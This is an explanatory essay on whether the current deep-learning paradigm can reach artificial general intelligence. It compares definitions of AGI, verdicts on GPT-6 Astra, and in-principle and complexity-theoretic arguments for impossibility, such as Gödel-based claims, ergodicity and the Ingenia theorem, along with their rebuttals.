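# Whether deep learning can lead to artificial general intelligence, and how the question can be tested

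## What do people mean by AGI and by the current paradigm, and what positions do they take?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The term distinguishes it from narrow systems, such as a program that can only play chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article about military technology, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists a few years later. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and several of the largest AI companies have since declared AGI their aim.

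Those companies rely on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their numerical weights to reduce error. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether this method can lead to AGI, partly because they hold different views of the method and partly because they use the term "AGI" differently.

### How a present-day system is built

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers in those layers, which often number in the hundreds of billions. A large language model (LLM), the core of today's general AI systems, takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

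Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. At each point they measure its error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The network learns the rules of grammar and the capitals of countries without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token. The error falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the network and its data. Formulas that describe this pattern, called scaling laws, helped persuade companies to pay for ever larger models.

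A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error. The model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. At first the graders were mostly people, or a separate network that imitated their ratings. Since about 2024, developers have relied heavily on tasks that a program can grade, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

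Training on such tasks makes good use of the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers. The network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a model that writes more steps does more calculation on the problem. It can also correct earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write chains that end in right answers, and a model may now write many thousands of tokens before it replies.

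A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in an ordinary program called a harness. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to run code or open a web page, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Repeating this loop turns the model into an agent, which works through many steps on its own. An agent fixing a faulty program might search the files, run the tests, change a line and run the tests again. The model's weights normally stay fixed during this process, so whatever the agent finds out is kept in the text it reads or in notes it saves.

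The current paradigm is large neural networks that are pretrained on data, trained further by reinforcement learning, and run as agents with tools. Its borders are not sharp. People dispute, for instance, whether a network joined to a proof checker (a program that verifies mathematical proofs line by line) still counts as deep learning. The harness, meaning the software around the network, can matter as much as the network itself. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with a standard harness that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

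As of December 2026, systems built in this way can do research mathematics, write software and operate a computer through its screen. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. These systems are less reliable when they work unsupervised for long periods. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business news site, reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if it has to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. The essay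 also describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and granted leave too freely, and the shop lost $62,000 in four months. Current systems are also still weak at retaining what they learn from experience, and they are worse at physical work than at work on a screen.

### Three definitions of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), classifies AI systems by generality, which is either narrow or general, and by performance relative to humans. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group consists of people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose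 is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A Competent AGI must reach the median on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and may far exceed it on some. The definition does not require a system to perform physical tasks, use a particular method or be deployed.

Morris and colleagues regard Competent AGI as the best match for most older definitions. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at Emerging. They did not specify which tasks a system must be tested on or what share it must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. This makes it easier to show that a system is not AGI than to show that it is, since a critic need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims about AGI, adds that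 the link from percentiles to levels needs further specification and that there is no fixed procedure for revising either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the scheme's treatment of generality as either present or absent. They propose five grades of breadth instead.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give a more exact definition in *A Definition of AGI*. They call a system an AGI if it can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they score the system on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system must score the full 100 to count as AGI.

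| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, long documents, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and reordering words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
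| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what a user said or showed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, making and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, comparing and reacting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and two graders could reach different totals. They also warn against relying on the total alone, because a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use. The list of authors counts in the definition's favour because it includes both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised the field's reliance on it.

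OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues put this bar at about their Exceptional level, well above Competent. They like that the definition focuses on results and that economic value can be measured. But they object that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and that a capable system may earn nothing for legal or social reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

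All three definitions use human ability as the standard. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, objects that human intelligence is not general, and uses an example from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning. If someone cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a random but fixed order, the same information would reach the brain. But LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because the wiring of the visual cortex depends on which signals lie near each other. Yampolskiy therefore reserves "AGI" for a system that can learn anything learnable, which makes it equivalent to superintelligence. Most of the dispute over deep learning concerns the lower standard of matching people.

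### One system, several verdicts

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither man named a definition or a test. Whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined.

The published scores give the claim little support when judged by the wording of OpenAI's own charter. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two other tests of agents. These scores are not conclusive, because the charter requires a comparison with people across most paid work, and a handful of tests cannot provide that comparison.

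The ten-ability score points more clearly to no. Hendrycks and colleagues list totals on their website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but Astra's maximum can be inferred. The consultancy Forrester observes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra loses whatever it learns during a run when the run ends. If its score for memory storage is therefore still zero, its total cannot exceed 90.

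DeepMind's levels don't settle whether Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. That is the right sort of comparison, but it covers only one kind of ability. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made that objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI. In June 2026, three months before Astra's release, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which adopts the Competent level as its definition of AGI, described the models of the time as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. There is no agreed set of tasks for checking whether Astra is general enough.

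Forrester answers yes. Its 2025 definition covers software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and learning that lasts for a single session is enough. Astra can therefore pass under this definition even though its failure to retain what it learns caps its score under another. Commercial interest also affects how people use the word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it is "sort of" here. Walsh agreed that AGI is a marketing term but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

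### Five positions

Surveys find researchers divided over whether current methods can reach AGI, and the wider debate has five positions. The most sweeping is that AGI is impossible in principle, meaning that no computer program of any size or design could have the general intelligence of a person. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds this view because he thinks human understanding involves something that no computation can reproduce.

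Other critics accept that the mind may be a kind of computation but deny that anyone will ever build its equal. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, argues that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. A solution may exist in principle, but as the problem gets larger, finding it requires more resources than anyone could have.

LeCun and Marcus think machines can reach human-level intelligence, but only with a method other than the current paradigm. LeCun wants systems that learn an internal model of how an environment behaves, called a world model, and use it to predict and plan. He rejects the current paradigm but keeps deep learning, since his proposals still rely on neural networks. Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs.

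Brockman thinks the current paradigm is enough to reach AGI. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGIs because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliability is not enough. A more cautious version of the view is that today's systems fall short of AGI, but that more computing power and steady refinement of the same methods will achieve it.

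The remaining position is that AGI could arrive without displacing human labour. Noah Smith, an economics writer, has argued that people could keep well-paid work even if machines became better than they are at every task. Unlike the other four positions, this one concerns AGI's effect on work rather than how to build it, so a person can hold it whether they think the current paradigm suffices or think AGI needs another method. Defining AGI as Replacement AI rules the position out, because Replacement AI by definition makes human labour economically obsolete.

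## Is AGI impossible in principle?

The claim that AGI is impossible in principle covers every program that anyone could ever write. Present failures cannot establish such a claim, so its proponents argue from philosophy, logic or the mathematics of prediction. The best-known arguments date from the 1960s to October 2026, and they differ a good deal in how much they would prove if they worked.

### Dreyfus on rules and skill

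The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, set out his case in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and expanded it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He was criticizing symbolic AI, the dominant method of the time, in which researchers wrote knowledge down as explicit statements and programmed computers to draw conclusions from them by logical rules. Their hopes included a computer chess champion by 1967.

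Dreyfus thought early AI researchers had misunderstood skill. A learner driver may follow rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver looks at the road and responds. People also recognize faces and find the right thing to say without working through rules they could state. They rely on a background of bodily habits, needs and culture, which lets them notice what matters in a situation and ignore the rest. Dreyfus argued that nobody could write this background down as a set of facts and rules.

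Dreyfus was right about chess in 1967, and hand-written rules never captured everyday competence. But current systems don't depend on such rules. Nobody gives a language model rules for when a remark is rude. What the network learns in training is about as hard to put into words as a driver's feel for the road. In 1992, he accepted that neural networks could capture some of the tendencies and attitudes he considered essential to expertise.

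A neural network still follows rules in one sense, because the computer carries out every multiplication by a fixed procedure, but these are rules for arithmetic and contain nothing about driving or manners. A computer can likewise simulate a storm by following rules, although the storm itself involves no rule-following. Dreyfus showed at most that experts do not consult rules, and laws might still describe what their brains do. Alan Turing had made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that no amount of searching would justify concluding that no such laws exist.

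In 2007 Dreyfus wrote that a program would also have to model the particular way people are embodied, with their needs, pleasures, pains and upbringing, so that things would matter to it as they matter to people. Language models clearly don't meet this requirement, but they may not need to meet it to be competent, because text holds much of the background that Dreyfus had in mind. GPT-5's near-perfect score for general knowledge on the ten-ability test supports this.

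### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of logic separates minds from machines, and Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. The theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, is that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial.

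Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system did prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is mechanical. It would then have proved both G and the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

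Lucas argued that minds are not machines, on the premise that a machine is essentially "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes this premise and disputes his conclusion. Suppose someone offers a machine M as a complete model of a mathematician's mind. Everything M can prove follows from some formal system, and if that system is consistent, there is a statement G that M cannot prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so she can do something that M cannot, and M is not a complete model of her mind. Lucas held that the same reasoning applies to any other machine. Penrose went further and proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can reproduce.

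The problem is the claim that the mathematician "sees that G is true". Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that as well as a person can. To assert G outright, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. M cannot prove this, because Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The mathematician probably can't know it either. If M were a complete model of her mind, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Even the best logicians have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a formal foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

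*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025), an anti-mechanist essay, states what the argument requires. The idealized mathematician must never endorse a false statement of the relevant kind, or must at least be entitled to trust the system she is reasoning about. She must also be able to reason about that system from outside, and a single fixed machine must represent all of her mathematical ability. Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, thinks the argument comes very close to succeeding, but in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) he also finds reason to doubt its main premise, that people can come to know the truth of G for every consistent system.

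Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. The arithmetic that runs a language model may be flawless, but the model's statements include falsehoods and contradictions, so they are not the theorems of a consistent system. The theorem therefore doesn't limit which truths the model might state. It would apply to a machine that never made mistakes, but people make mistakes too, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians are an exception.

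### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, obtain a theorem from the same construction by claiming less. Rina Panigrahy works at Google Research and Vatsal Sharan at the University of Southern California. They consider any AI system that, when given a task, either answers or abstains, and they define three properties:

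- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a task, the system has some chance above zero of solving that task too.

No system can have all three properties. Suppose a system A judges whether computer programs halt, meaning that they eventually stop. In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input. Let P be a program that runs A on P's own code. If A outputs "halts", P loops forever. If A outputs anything else, including "don't know", P stops at once.

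An accurate A cannot output "halts", because P would then run forever. It cannot output "does not halt" either, because P would then stop. So A has to abstain, in which case P halts. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that P halts, so people can solve a task that A cannot.

The full proof also covers systems that involve chance and systems that may never finish. Further training would not remove the problem, because if developers trained the system to handle P, someone could write a new program that calls the improved system instead.

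Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. The network version is interesting because it concerns finite problems, which a computer could solve by brute force. For a network of any given size, they construct a case in which an accurate, trusted system must take almost as many steps as the size of the network, while a person can prove the answer with a proof of fixed length.

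A system that may sometimes err can still run into the same limit. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a *calibrated* system, whose stated probabilities are roughly right: if it outputs "halts" with probability *p*, the program's true chance of halting must lie within 0.25 of *p*. For every such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, yet on which the system always abstains. Every current language model is sometimes wrong, and nobody can guarantee that it meets even this loose standard of calibration. As far as anyone knows, the same is true of every person. Neither theorem prevents such a system from being human-level.

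The theorem also uses a stricter standard than the usual definitions of AGI. It disqualifies a system that can never solve even one task a person can solve, whereas DeepMind's Competent level allows some failures. Panigrahy and Sharan note that a system subject to their limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The proof also does not show that humans have an ability that machines lack. A second machine that assumed A was accurate could follow the same proof and correctly report that P halts. It would succeed where A fails because P calls A and does not call the second machine. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their aim from that of Lucas and Penrose, and say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from AI systems in general. Their theorem does rule out a machine that people know to be infallible and that also matches them on everything they can prove.

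### Ergodicity and the unpredictable world

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025; first edition 2022) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university, reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). According to Rapaport, they hold that engineers could build human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a complex system, and they believe that no mathematics can predict complex systems well enough.

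Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can emulate a mind only partially, just as a forecast only partially emulates the weather. The weather is an example of what they call a complex system. The parts of such a system and their interactions change over time, energy flows through it, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and small differences can grow into large ones.

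Landgrebe and Smith state their argument most precisely in their October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they base it on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking across many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble taken from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Across many players, average wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05 per round, a gain of 5%. Over many rounds, a single player will see about as many good rounds as bad ones, so the typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

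The two figures soon lead to very different results. Suppose each player starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The average across all possible outcomes is about $13,000, but a player with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones ends up with 52 cents. A few enormous winners pull up the average, so someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to any one player.

Machine learning theory connects this gamble to AI. A low average error on the training examples reliably predicts future error only if future examples come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely to turn up as it was in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution that a system meets after training always differs from the one that produced its training data. Good results in training and testing therefore guarantee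 nothing about later performance.

The gamble shows a gap in this reasoning because it is non-ergodic yet easy to learn. A program that recorded a few hundred rounds would find two multipliers, each turning up about half the time, and could work out that the typical player loses about 5% a round. The rules of the game stay the same. A world whose rules keep changing poses a different problem, but a process can be non-ergodic even if its rules never change. Landgrebe and Smith say the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems. That is fair, but they then need separate evidence that the real world changes in ways that defeat learning.

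The theory's guarantees no longer hold once the distribution changes, but a system may still perform well, depending on how much changed and what it had learned. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, accepts that exact solutions are out of reach for most complex systems, but doubts that good enough approximations are also out of reach. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity has no general exact solution, but NASA still steered its DART spacecraft into an asteroid and changed the asteroid's path.

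### Can a computer simulate a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to two theoretical arguments that AGI is possible. One is based on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. According to this argument, if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, then some network can reproduce it.

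Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but does not show that training will find them. It also concerns a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs, while the world keeps producing new kinds of input, and the right response to a situation may not be a stable function at all. The first point is correct and widely accepted, and the theorem alone is a poor reason to expect AGI. But it does remove one possible objection, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that representational capacity is not the bottleneck.

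The other argument is based on physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, an idea now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle holds, a computer could simulate a brain, and the simulated brain would respond to events as the original does.

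Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. They also argue that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with everything around the brain that affects it, and that nobody can measure all of this. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain and could not predict an open environment.

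The last reply does not help them, because a living brain cannot predict an open environment either, yet people cope. A simulation that did whatever the brain would do, including anything surprising, would be as intelligent as the brain, which is enough for AGI.

The reply about measurement is stronger, but it changes the kind of impossibility at issue. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They say they do not consider the dynamics of a complex system uncomputable once someone knows them, but they claim that nobody will ever obtain a model of those dynamics. Penrose, by contrast, thinks no program could do what a mind does. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith even allowed that something without human DNA or neurons could evolve the ability to converse, if it had real intentions and enough time under environmental pressure.

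Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved AGI impossible. As an example of mathematical impossibility, they cite Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable proof. They argue that existing mathematics cannot model complex systems and that better mathematics would need discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus. Rapaport thinks this shows only that nobody knows how to model such systems at present, just as people who lived before Newton and Leibniz could not have foreseen the calculus.

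### Would the argument also rule out human learning?

People are intelligent even though they learn from a limited past and have to act in a future that differs from it, so this alone cannot make intelligence impossible. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a relevant difference between brains and computers. They say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is close to how they define intelligence.

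The mismatch between past and future does not make AGI impossible in principle, because human brains face it too. Natural selection shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then spends a long childhood learning. Both processes draw only on the past. If these processes equip people for situations that no ancestor ever met, then a limited past can be enough to prepare a learner for a new future. Computers may still be unable to learn in this way, but there would have to be some other reason.

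Simon questions how well people cope with complex systems. No one can tell whether it will be raining on a given street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both sunscreen and an umbrella. Few investors beat the stock market. Simon argues that people do not cope if coping means mastering complex systems as a perfect model would allow. If it means getting by with rough approximations and rules of thumb, then computers can use those too, and their models are the best tools anyone has for hurricanes.

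Landgrebe and Smith have replied that this was never their argument. They think people cope because the brain is itself a complex system and not a computer. But then they must show that intelligence depends on this complexity and that a computer cannot have it. Simon doubts both claims. He points out that training a neural network already has several of the features on their list. The weights keep changing, the process can be close to chaotic, and it is non-ergodic, because training often settles into one of many possible solutions and stays there. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a computer can produce output that resembles a complex system's without being one. That may be so, but most researchers define AGI by what a system can do.

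### Must a machine copy a brain?

There is another objection to the premise that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain. Simon distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same type. No model can predict exactly where a hurricane now at sea will come ashore, but a model can produce a realistic hurricane. Similarly, it may be possible to build a machine with human-level intelligence even if no machine could make every choice a particular person would make. Simon also compares the drum machines of the 1980s, which still produced music even though they could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing and sounded recognizably different.

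Rapaport similarly argues that human intelligence covers a range, and that a machine only has to fall within it. He adds that AI researchers mostly want to reproduce what the mind accomplishes, by whatever method works, rather than the brain's inner workings. Landgrebe and Smith respond that he misread them, since they never required a perfect emulation. They argue that no mathematical model, however approximate, can capture how even a parrot deals with a new situation.

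If they are right about the parrot, engineers will not design intelligence from a theory of how brains work. Deep learning doesn't start from such a theory, because training finds the weights automatically. Landgrebe and Smith recognized in 2019 that this process yields equations no human could have written. They now maintain that such models cannot capture complex systems either, but they support this with the argument about changing distributions, which has the gaps described above. That argument concerns how reliable these systems will be in new conditions, which experiments can test.

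### What the arguments forbid

Dreyfus originally predicted that programs working from explicit rules would not reach everyday human competence, and he was right about symbolic AI. That argument does not rule out anything a learning system might do. He later argued that such competence requires human needs and a human upbringing. Evidence could in principle contradict this claim, but he named no task at which a system without them must fail.

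It is hard to think of any observation that would refute Lucas and Penrose. AI systems now prove difficult theorems, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Any such proof lies within a formal system, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines could find proofs of that kind. A machine can also print "G is true" about the Gödel sentence G of any system described to it. Lucas and Penrose could reply that the machine doesn't see why G is true the way a person does, and no output would settle whether it does. Their conclusion about minds could therefore be true even if a machine had every ability in the usual definitions of AGI.

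People can check one consequence of Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem. If a system always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input, it will either abstain or give a wrong answer when asked about the program that calls it. But this is true of weak and strong systems alike, so the result cannot show whether a particular system is an AGI. People also could not observe the combination that the theorem forbids, because no finite number of correct answers establishes that a system never errs.

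In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that no machine could hold a convincing conversation on open-ended subjects. They wrote that developers would never have enough training data, and that reinforcement learning could not help because a machine has no way to score a conversation. At that time GPT-2, an early language model, had correctly answered only 4.1% of the questions on one test. Chatbots now converse on almost any subject, and developers trained them partly by reinforcement learning, with scores based on people's ratings. Landgrebe and Smith still regard these chatbots as narrow AI because, they argue, the chatbots can respond only within the limits of their training material.

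In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith criticize the tests on which AI systems score well, partly because answers have leaked into the training data. They concede that such flaws do not prove their thesis. The thesis is about every possible machine, whereas a flaw in a test shows only that the test cannot establish an ability. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of text that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, because an OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem when nobody had published one. They could reply that the proof recombined known techniques and so was not new in the relevant sense. But if they treat every success as proof that the task was not new, no success could ever count against them. They propose tests that use fresh material held back from training, but the results can count against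 the thesis only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as new.

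## Is human-level intelligence too hard for any machine to learn or compute?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*², and intractable if no method does. When *n* is 100, a method that needs *n*² steps finishes in 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps finishes in about 10³⁰, which would take a computer about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

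Some critics of AI think human-level intelligence is too hard for any machine to learn or compute. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts their arguments by the proposed obstacle: a task may be impossible to compute, intractable, too complex for the network to represent, or impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. Surprisingly many of the arguments are about learning, including the only one with a claimed proof that AGI is out of reach.

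### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give that proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour under favourable conditions. The data contain no errors, Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program is certain to exist.

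They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* binary digits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in that situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of those that people might show in *s*. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

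The fraction |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| is the expected score from choosing at random, so the program only has to beat chance by the margin ε(*n*). Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds with probability δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can be small, but they must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*, so a margin of 1/*n* is large enough.

According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single binary digit, is promised that one of two cases holds, and has to say which. In the first case, some efficient program of at most a given size always predicts *y* from *x*. In the second, no program within that size limit, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss.

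Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this puzzle is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction, supposing that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. The puzzle's solver can then give M the puzzle's samples, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and use fresh samples to test the program that M returns. The solver repeats this many times and keeps the best program. If that program clearly beats chance, the solver answers "perfect", and otherwise it answers "chance".

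For example, let *n* be 100, and suppose that M succeeds in one run out of 100 and then returns a program that is right 51% of the time. Over 500 runs, the probability of at least one success is above 99%. On a million fresh samples, the successful program gets about 510,000 right. If no good program exists, even the best program might get only about 501,000 right. Luck would typically shift either figure by only about 500. The procedure is fast if M is fast, so M would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance and to every problem in NP, and M cannot exist if there is no such solution.

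Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable and that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They extend the conclusion to general abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could make all the pieces and join them efficiently, they would have solved the intractable problem.

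### An arbitrary distribution or a human one?

Ingenia needs a method that can learn human behaviour, but the proof works only if that method can also learn whatever the puzzle supplies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this extra requirement as the central flaw. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to contain objects and surfaces. A method could exploit that structure to learn human behaviour well and still fail at Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction.

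The same proof would rule out things that computers have already done. It uses no facts about people, so every step would still hold if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Yet a neural network learned to classify ImageNet photographs in 2012. Guerzhoy points out that the argument would even make it intractable to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than a mid-grey.

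Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict the theorem to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and van Rooij has stressed this restriction on social media. The restriction doesn't answer the objection, because it still allows cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles such a function. Psychologists critical of AI have continued to cite the theorem as showing that AI systems cannot reliably approximate human cognition. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

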